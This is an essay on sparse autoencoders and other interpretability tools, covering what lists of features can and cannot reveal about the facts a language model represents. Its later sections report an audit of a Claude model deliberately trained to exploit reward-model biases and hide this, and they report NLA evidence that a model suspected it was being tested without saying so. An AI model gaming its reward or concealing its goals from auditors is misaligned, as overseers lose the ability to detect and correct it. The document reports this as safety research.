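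Matryoshka SAEs take more compute to train, because every group needs its own reconstruction. The method doesn't ensure that different runs, or runs at different sparsity levels, will find the same features. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity still falls as these SAEs get larger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four types of SAE on constructed data in which some features were much rarer than others. The Matryoshka SAE and two of the other types each recovered fewer than one in ten of the true features. The Matryoshka SAE found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

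These results make Matryoshka SAEs a good choice for someone who needs general latents with fewer exceptions. Peng and colleagues think that large SAEs with enough active latents will make such designs less necessary. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches directly on the first-letter task.

### Chess and Othello boards

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested SAEs against propositions that anyone can check from a game, such as "there is a knight on f3", rather than categories such as a first letter or a continent. It used two small models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. The models receive only lists of moves, not the board, so they have to keep track of the position to predict legal moves. Earlier researchers had shown that linear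 probes could read the position from the activations.

For chess, the researchers wrote down 768 propositions, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. For Othello, where a disc is black or white, they wrote down 128. They trained more than 500 SAEs on each model and scored them in two ways.

Coverage takes the best F1 score that any single latent achieves on each proposition and averages these scores over all the propositions. Board reconstruction can use several latents to predict one proposition. For each proposition, the researchers first use 1,000 games to find every latent for which the proposition is true at least 95% of the time when the latent fires. On another 1,000 games, they predict that the proposition is true if any of those latents fires, and compute the F1 score for the whole board.

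Splitting affects the two measures differently. Suppose no latent detects a knight on f3 in general, but one detects it alongside a pawn on e4 and another alongside a castled king. If neither has false positives and each catches a different 40% of the cases, the best single latent has an F1 score of only 0.57. Together they catch 80%, which gives a score of 0.89. Someone who knows which latents to combine can therefore recover the simple fact from a dictionary that has no single latent for it.

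Karvonen and colleagues found latents for particular pieces on particular squares and for more abstract patterns, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Many other latents reflected only surface properties, such as which characters were in the list of moves.

In another early test, also from 2024, Huben and colleagues found latents for only 9 of 180 board features in the Othello model.

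Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with four other types in board tests on the chess model. The Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as the others when at most 150 latents were active, and somewhat worse above that. The researchers point out that 150 active latents is already a large number for a model with only 512 dimensions.

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tested whether illegal moves can be detected from the Othello model's activations. Their detector, which uses no labels, measures how far the activation moves from one turn to the next and compares the turns before and after the move. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Measuring the distance between latent activations instead raised this to about 75% with the best of eight types of SAE, and several of the other types also helped. The scores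 for legal and illegal moves still overlapped a lot. The detector also treats the latents as a group, so it doesn't show that any single latent stands for "this move is illegal".

A correct board doesn't prove that the model treats the position as a single state. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues on an Othello model trained on championship games. Two openings led to the same position, but the model predicted a move after one and rejected it after the other.

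Board games are the most favourable setting for this kind of test because the facts are few, they all have the same form, and the model needs nearly all of them to predict legal moves. Researchers studying the activations of a general language model have no list of 768 propositions to start from.

### Names that a model recognises

Researchers have tested general language models for a simpler kind of fact, whether the model can recall anything about a person or thing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared latents at the last token of a name. They found some that fired almost only on names the model could recall facts about, and others that fired almost only on names it couldn't.

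The method needs a list of known names and a list of unknown ones. A later description, *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), gives "Harry Potter" as a known name and "Jaime Vasquez", which the researchers made up, as an unknown one. The researchers score every latent by how well it separates the lists and keep the latents with the most extreme scores.

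These latents affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues increased the "known" latent while asking about an invented athlete, the model became more likely to make up an answer. This is better evidence than a high F1 score, because a latent can separate the two lists even if the model doesn't use it.

The finding helps predict when a model will invent facts. However, the same latent fires for Harry Potter and a famous athlete, so it doesn't show what the model knows about either. The two lists also reduce recognition to yes or no, although a model may know an athlete's sport but not their birthplace.

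### Ordinary probes and random directions

A researcher who has labelled examples can train a linear probe on them without using an SAE. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using a large set of classification tasks on topics from news to arithmetic. They chose conditions that might favour SAEs, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. If latents match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on them should need less evidence.

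SAE classifiers did best on some tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In the first-letter tests, too, the probes beat the best latent of every SAE. The SAEs may still have kept some of the information. A probe can use the whole activation and is trained to detect a chosen property, while an SAE has to divide a limited number of latents among everything in the text before anyone chooses a property to test.

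*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from 2026, tested whether high scores require a well-trained dictionary. Earlier studies had found plausible labels even for SAEs on randomly initialised transformers. This study used normally trained language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 73,728 latents, and restricted part of the SAE instead. One version kept the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder weights. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move only while its similarity to its random start was at least 0.8.

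The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90, and 0.69 for detecting a concept with a single latent, compared with 0.72. On a test of changing one fact about an entity without changing others, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

Calling these directions "random" is slightly misleading, though. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction perpendicular to that point. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, nearly every feature is close to perpendicular to a random starting point, so each soft-frozen latent could still learn a good deal about a feature. Its encoder was also free to learn when the latent should fire.

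The fully frozen versions are a harsher test. With random decoder directions, the explained variance of one type of SAE fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score of another type fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. But the score for detecting a concept with a single latent was 0.70 whether or not the decoder was trained, and 0.65 with random encoder weights, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match a broad concept such as a news topic by chance.

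This weakens any claim that rests only on the best latent for a category, especially a broad one. A fair test would also measure how well the best latent from a frozen SAE does on the same categories. The problem is smaller for the board games, where a latent has to correctly indicate one piece on one square 95% of the time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents the results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

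### Distinctions that nobody labelled

All the tests with fixed answers depend on a researcher's idea of what the answers should look like, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge for their own measures. The researcher's idea can be wrong. In the Othello model, researchers first looked for whether each disc was black or white, which linear probes could not read well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes worked with those labels. A latent that perfectly tracked "my disc on d3" would have scored poorly on a test for black discs, because it would be wrong on every other turn.

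The Othello researchers could discover their mistake because they knew the rules of the game and had only a few ways to describe the board. A language model may have features that correspond to no word in any language, and no list of categories would include them.

Peng and colleagues also searched their largest Gemini dictionary, without using labels, for pairs in which one latent fires on most of the texts that activate the other and on many that don't. They found 114,762 such pairs, some of which form chains, such as from food to potatoes to hash browns and from music to jazz to John Coltrane. The search can find hierarchies that nobody thought to test. But it keeps a pair only if the general latent fires on at least about 70% of the specific latent's texts, so it leaves out the worst cases of absorption and can't show how common they are.

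Peng and other colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. That fits the comparisons with probes, which need labels that nobody has for an unknown concept. Without labels, researchers also can't measure the recall of a newly discovered latent. They could use a test like that of Tian and colleagues, but it only measures whether the latent fires on texts similar to those that already activate it.

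## What a list of features can and cannot say about the facts a model represents

Even if a dictionary matched every feature of a model exactly, the latents active on an input would not be a list of the facts the model represents there. Most features are concepts, which are neither true nor false, while facts are propositions. For example, a list containing "Paris", "capital" and "France" does not contain the proposition that Paris is the capital of France.

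### Concepts and propositions

Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if latents for killing and for humans are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the full proposition wouldn't tell us the system's propositional attitude, which is whether it believes the proposition, aims to make it true or merely supposes it. A system that represents a group of people being refused loans might be describing what happens or working towards it.

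A plain sum of features also loses the relations between them. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. If the activation is the duck vector plus the capybara vector, a capybara perched on a duck produces exactly the same activation. One way for a network to keep the two scenes apart is

$$r = Ax + By,$$

where $x$ is the animal on top, $y$ is the animal underneath, and the fixed matrices $A$ and $B$ send the same animal in different directions. An SAE trained on such activations would probably learn one latent for a duck on top and another for a duck underneath. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features, because both stand for the same concept. An inventory would list every animal twice, although the duplicates would at least show which animal was on top.

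Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a conjecture, but *Slot Machines* (2026) reports something similar in language models. A single token can carry information about both the current entity and the previous one, and the directions for "the current entity has this trait" and "the previous entity has this trait" are nearly perpendicular.

Some latents may correspond to whole propositions. Chalmers mentions a latent in a Claude model for a piece of code being unsafe, and the chess SAEs had latents for particular pieces on particular squares. There are only 768 such propositions in chess. Among 6,000 people, there are about 36 million propositions of the form "this person knows that person", which is more than the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Chalmers rules out a separate latent for every proposition. A model has to build most propositions from parts,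 so an inventory of facts would need to record how the parts fit together.

It is also uncertain whether latents are parts of meanings. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) imagines printing each English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be interchangeable, so one could rebuild many words from a shared stock, but the columns would reveal nothing about what the words mean. Similarly, rebuilding an activation from latents doesn't show that the latents are units of meaning. People's ability to interpret many latents is better evidence that they are.

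Grindrod also looks at the latents active on the word "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth", near the start of *Moby-Dick*. In the SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained on a one-layer model, four latents account for nearly all the activity. They respond to forms of "grow", to words ending in "-ing", to text likely to continue with "me" or "myself", and to verbs that involve parts of the body. These latents describe the word's role rather well, but none of them is a claim about the narrator. Grindrod chose the example because it was unusually clean.

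### Binding

Suppose a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. It has to keep track of which person goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how models do this, mainly in a version of LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters. They hypothesized that the model attaches one tag to both Alice and France and a different tag to both Bob and Thailand, and that when asked about Bob, it looks for the country with Bob's tag. They call these tags binding IDs.

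In the simplest version, the model adds the tag to the representation of the country:

$$\Gamma(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

Here $f(a)$ is a vector for country $a$, and $b(k)$ is the tag for the $k$th pair. People have their own tags, which the model adds in the same way. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two tags by averaging over many texts. They then swapped the tags on the two countries and changed nothing else.

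Before the swap, the model answered 99% to 100% of questions correctly. Afterwards it answered at most 3% correctly, because it paired each person with the other person's country. Swapping the tags on the people instead had the same effect. Swapping both sets restored the original pairing, and the model again answered 97% to 99% of questions correctly. Adding random vectors instead of the tag differences had almost no effect.

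After the swap, the activations contained the same concepts (Alice, Bob, France and Thailand), but the model placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. A list of the active concepts would not have shown the change.

An SAE might not learn the tags. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that tags only have to differ from one another, so they could be effectively random, in which case an SAE would have no recurring directions to learn. Feng and Steinhardt found that combinations of tags also work as tags, which makes them more like a continuous quantity than a set of separate features.

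Losing the tags would barely affect the usual measures of an SAE's quality. Suppose the part of an activation that stands for Thailand has length 10 and the tag, perpendicular to it, has length 1. An SAE that reconstructs the Thailand part perfectly but drops the tag has a squared error of 1 out of a total squared length of 101, or about 1%, yet its output no longer contains the information about who lives in Thailand.

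Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a method other than tags. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that tracking entities by position works well at the beginning and end of a text but unreliably in the middle. The models supplement it with two other mechanisms, one that looks up an entity through the word paired with it and one that uses a pointer to the entity itself. Someone who decoded only one of these three mechanisms would miss some pairings.

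Researchers can still produce short lists of propositions. Chalmers describes later work by Feng and others that uses one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to identify which names are bound to which countries. This produces statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". The researchers have to choose the kinds of statement in advance, but Chalmers suggests that SAEs might eventually supply the concepts for a more open-ended version.

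### Active and stored facts

The model learned where Alice lives from the prompt, so that fact had to be in its activations. During training, it learned that Paris is the capital of France, and its weights store that fact even when the text is about something else. Chalmers compares this to a sleeping person who still believes that Paris is the capital of France.

An SAE describes only activations. Running it over a lot of text would reveal many concepts the model uses, but not everything the weights allow the model to work out. For example, Claude could name the London boroughs that had no latent in the SAE.

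Stored facts are also hard to count. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. One could say that the model stores a single fact unreliably, or that it stores two separate facts, one about the tower and one about Rome.

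A complete list of beliefs may be impossible for any system. Someone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could replace the one about the moon. Likewise, a model that can add reliably can answer far more sums than its weights could store one by one.

Chalmers therefore proposes a more limited goal, which he calls thought logging. A thought log would record a system's most relevant attitudes over time. For a chess player, it might contain the goal of winning and a judgment, with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win. To keep the log finite, researchers could include only active judgments, only the most significant ones, or only those that match a search.

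Chalmers sees SAEs as a partial step towards recording a model's propositions and attitudes. Their main advantage is that nobody has to specify the concepts in advance, so running one on every token could produce a log of active concepts. But someone would first have to separate the latents that represent concepts from those that reflect tendencies in the model's behaviour. A latent that fires when a model is being sycophantic may be of the second kind, since a person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy. The log would also leave out the propositions and attitudes.

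### One activation, two dictionaries

Different dictionaries can describe the same activation with different latents and still give a researcher the same information about it. Suppose a text about a hotel in Paris produces the activation (4, 3). Dictionary A has a latent for cities with direction (1, 0) and a latent for France with direction (0, 1), so it describes the activation as 4 units of "city" and 3 of "France". Dictionary B has a latent for French cities with direction (0.8, 0.6), so it describes the same activation as 5 units of "French city".

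A researcher also has a linear probe for whether prices in the text are likely to be in euros. The probe computes $w \cdot x$ with $w = (-0.5, 1)$, and a positive result means yes. For this activation, the result is −2 + 3 = 1. The latents in either dictionary give the same result. In dictionary A, each unit of "city" contributes −0.5 and each unit of "France" contributes 1, so the total is 4 × (−0.5) + 3 × 1 = 1. In dictionary B, each unit of "French city" contributes 0.2, so the total is 5 × 0.2 = 1.

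The same holds for any two dictionaries that reconstruct $x$ exactly. If one has directions $d_i$ with activation values $f_i$, and the other has directions $e_j$ with values $g_j$, then

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b + \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) = w \cdot b' + \sum_j g_j\,(w \cdot e_j),$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the constants that the two decoders add. The dictionaries can differ in how many latents are active and in what those latents stand for, but the readout is the same. In the exact case this is true of any function of the activation, including everything that later layers compute from it.

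Real reconstructions have errors. If each one is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true activation, then

$$|w \cdot \hat{x}_A - w \cdot \hat{x}_B| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\big(\|\hat{x}_A - x\| + \|x - \hat{x}_B\|\big) \;\le\; 2\|w\|\varepsilon.$$

The length of $w$ in the example is about 1.12. If the error is at most 0.2, each readout is within about 0.22 of the true value, and the answer is still yes with both dictionaries. If the error is 1, the two dictionaries could lead to different answers. The activation in the example has length 5, so the 41% error that Nelson and colleagues measured for ordinary SAEs on Pythia-160M would be an error of about 2.

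The bound describes the worst case, in which the whole error lies along $w$. In hundreds of dimensions, most of an error usually points elsewhere, so the readouts will normally agree much more closely than the bound guarantees. But if both SAEs leave out what the probe is meant to detect, their readouts would agree with each other and both be wrong.

This argument makes disagreement between dictionaries seem less serious, but the dictionaries also seem less important. A researcher who has $w$ can apply it directly to the activation, so an SAE can help only by providing readouts to try. Each latent's encoder is a readout followed by a threshold or a competition with other latents. The encoder for "France" in dictionary A will therefore work on the hotel text even if the researcher prefers dictionary B, which has no such latent.

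### Which claims survive a change of dictionary

The readout argument helps to sort the claims that someone might make after looking at a list of latents:

| Claim | With another dictionary | Causal test |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents this fact here | Survives if both reconstructions keep it | Change the fact in the activation and see whether the answers follow |
| The model represents nothing else that matters | May fail | Remove everything outside the list and look for changes in behaviour |
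| The model represents a certain number of facts | Changes with the dictionary | Possible only for a fixed set of questions |
| Two models represent the same facts | Lists may differ even for one model | Make matching changes in both and compare the effects |

A probe's success shows that the activation contains information about a fact, but the model may never use that information. Chalmers notes that many philosophical theories of representation require a state to carry information about the thing it represents, to affect what the system does in ways that fit that thing, or both. Interventions test the second condition.

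For a relation, the intervention should change which entity has which attribute and keep the concepts the same, as Feng and Steinhardt's did. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a careful version of this test, which estimates the tags using half of the entities and swaps them on the other half. A swap succeeds only if the model gives the other entity's attribute, so merely disrupting the model's output is not enough.

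A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that copies information about the previous word into the current one. A probe might detect toxic language using the copied direction, while the model predicts the next word mostly from the original direction. Removing the copied direction would then have little effect even though the model represents toxicity. In the models that *Slot Machines* tested, information about the previous entity was present but seemed to have only limited uses.

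The claim that a model represents nothing beyond the listed features matters most to an auditor, because the model may have concealed knowledge, but it is also the claim that the list supports least. A latent may be inactive even though its feature is present, because a more specific latent has absorbed that feature. The feature may also have no latent, or the fact may depend on how the listed latents are bound together.

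*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to the study, reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. The model then learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this behavior.

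An AI agent had to discover that the model represented the fact that it was exploiting errors in reward models. SAEs trained on ordinary text did not reliably help. They had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the habits. An auditor relying on those latents might have concluded that the model had strange habits but did not represent their source. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the documents about the fake research, but an auditor looking for an unknown secret would not know which documents to include.

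Researchers can test whether an SAE's features are complete by replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, whatever the SAE left out made no difference on those inputs. But if an omitted fact affects one input in a million, a test on 100,000 random inputs would miss it about 90% of the time.

A researcher can more easily test whether a particular fact is absent, by training probes for it at several layers and on different tokens, then trying interventions based on each result. Repeated failure would be reasonable evidence that the model does not represent the fact, but researchers can only test this way for facts they think to look for.

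**The number of facts.** The hotel text activates two latents in one dictionary and one in the other, and neither number is a count of facts. Counting how many countries' capitals a model can name is meaningful because the list of countries is fixed in advance. If Peng and colleagues are right about atoms, even the number of atoms would be closer to the size of a vocabulary than to the number of things the model believes.

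Comparing SAE feature lists may not show whether two models represent the same facts. SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds learn many different latents, so a difference between two models' lists may come from the SAEs rather than the models. A probe trained on one model will not work on another either, because directions in their activation spaces have different meanings.

Grindrod discusses an alternative used for word meanings, which is to check whether a word has the same nearest neighbours in both spaces. This doesn't depend on any dictionary, but it is a weak test of shared beliefs, since two models could both place Paris near Lyon and disagree about which is the capital. A better comparison would take a fixed set of propositions, find a readout for each in both models, and check that changing it has the same consequences in both.

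### Is there a true list to find?

Peng and colleagues make the best case for continuing to look for a complete list of atoms. Their theory explains why common latents should survive as dictionaries grow, and many do. Earlier studies that found instability often limited the number of active latents too strictly. A complete list of atoms would contain concepts rather than facts, but would still be valuable. If researchers also understood how the model binds concepts together, they could search for propositions of any kind without choosing the relations first.

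A complete list of features might support some claims about what a model lacks. A model that could not represent a particular chemical could not have plans involving it. But the absence of a feature for that chemical would not prove that the model cannot represent it, because a model can identify something by combining more general concepts. For example, it could identify New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state".

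Leask and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose, treat dictionaries more as tools. On this view, no single dictionary has to be correct. A researcher looking for broad categories can use a small dictionary or a Matryoshka SAE, and one looking for rare topics can use a larger one. The readout argument fits this approach well, since dictionaries with different latents can all describe an activation accurately. However, an auditor who takes this approach can't expect to check everything on one final list.

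Other researchers reject the strong feature hypothesis, an assumption that makes the search for a final list attractive. It holds that everything a network represents has its own direction in activation space, with a meaning that people can understand in isolation. There is good evidence that networks represent many things this way, but that doesn't establish that they represent everything this way. A network could, for example, use a direction to count the steps of an internal procedure. That direction would be hard to interpret from the input text because it makes sense only as part of the procedure.

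The critics also draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can represent something without storing it in any particular place. In his example, a programmer complains that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description helps predict the program's moves, but no line of its code contains such a rule, and the behaviour comes from many other rules acting together.

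If a language model had a harmful goal of this kind, even a perfect list of its features might not include it. Checking every feature therefore might not be enough to prove a model safe, so researchers also need to study how features work together and what the model does. This possibility does not show that language models have important goals that such a list would miss, and it gives no reason to distrust a feature that researchers have found and tested.

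More generally, there may be no single correct answer to what a system believes. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or something like "a set of attached rabbit parts", and with suitable changes to the rest of the translation, either would fit everything the speakers say. Donald Davidson extended the problem to beliefs, which an interpreter has to work out together with the meanings of words.

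*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies this to thought logging. If incompatible sets of beliefs and desires fit the evidence about an AI system equally well, its thought log depends partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that defenders of thought logging must either abandon this view of interpretation or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

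Chalmers's partial reply is that researchers can inspect an AI system's activations and weights and rerun it under different conditions, while Quine and Davidson's interpreter observes only behaviour. This extra evidence rules out many interpretations. For example, an assistant that flatters its users may want to please them, or it may want high ratings and expect flattery to earn them. Its behaviour may look the same either way in ordinary use, but an experiment in which flattery lowers the ratings could distinguish these motives.

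Even full access to a model might leave several interpretations that no experiment could distinguish. This would often matter less for safety than for philosophy, because these interpretations would also predict the same behaviour, so auditors who recorded different interpretations could still issue the same warnings.

### Questions instead of a list

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the owner of a vault wants a truthful answer to whether the diamond is still there. A reliable readout of that one fact would be enough, however many features it involved, so the owner does not need a list of the facts the model represents.

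A readout for the diamond is hard to find because it would agree with a readout for the diamond's image on the camera in every case that people can label. The readout argument doesn't help to choose between them, since both have stable values under any accurate dictionary. Researchers might find both candidates with an SAE and use interventions to show that they affect the model's plans differently, but they would still have to work out which one represents the diamond.

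Questions also help only if people know what to ask. Olah hoped to rule out dangers that nobody had imagined, which seems to require a more open-ended method. Chalmers's suggestion of searching a system's attitudes is partly open-ended, since an auditor could ask for every active goal that involves deceiving the user without naming a particular deception. Nobody can yet run such a search reliably.

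### Descriptions in ordinary language

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which replace the list of latents with a short written description. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for making this error small:

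$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $V$ is the verbalizer, $z$ is its description and $R$ is the reconstructor. $V$ and $R$ both start as copies of the model under study. The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into nonsense while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude. After that stage, the NLAs explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60% to 80%.

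Sentences can express relations and attitudes that a list of concepts leaves out. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its internal state, written as sentences, suggested that well before it wrote any Russian, the model represented the user as a Russian speaker writing in a second language. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

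Paraphrasing a description, reordering its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Two descriptions can divide up the content differently and still preserve most of the same information, as can two dictionaries that reconstruct the same activation.

The team also tested whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time, though some of the results were odd.

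In the audit of the deliberately misaligned model, agents with an NLA could identify the root cause even without access to the training data. Some NLA descriptions labelled the model's habits as known biases of reward models, a connection the SAEs had missed. But this worked only for an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but never reward models. So when an NLA description omits a fact, that is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

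The same problem appeared more directly when researchers used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those evaluations the model never mentioned it in its answers. In an evaluation about blackmail, however, the NLA detected less suspicion than the model openly expressed. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response, but even tokens right next to the stated suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it.

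NLA descriptions also contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description listed a particular chronicle as a cited source, though the text never mentioned it. Such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses, then checking those hypotheses by other means.

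Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with models trained to answer specific questions about an activation. Such models are convenient, but rewording a question could change their scores by about 10%, and the question itself can suggest a false answer. An unprompted mention of Russian by an NLA is therefore better evidence than a yes to "Is the user Russian?" Question answering takes less compute when the auditor already knows what to ask, since an NLA has to generate up to 500 tokens for each activation.

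It is also hard to tell whether an NLA's description comes from the activation or is a plausible story inferred by the verbalizer. A linear probe can do little more than measure what is in the activation, but a verbalizer is a full language model and can add its own inferences. Claude wrote its first training examples by guessing, from the text alone, what a model reading that text might be thinking. This closely resembles the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues warned about.

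The audit suggests that NLAs do more than this, since the prompts did not mention the invented study. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights also contained information about the study. The verbalizer may have extracted the information from the activation, or the activation may have caused it to retrieve the information from its own weights.
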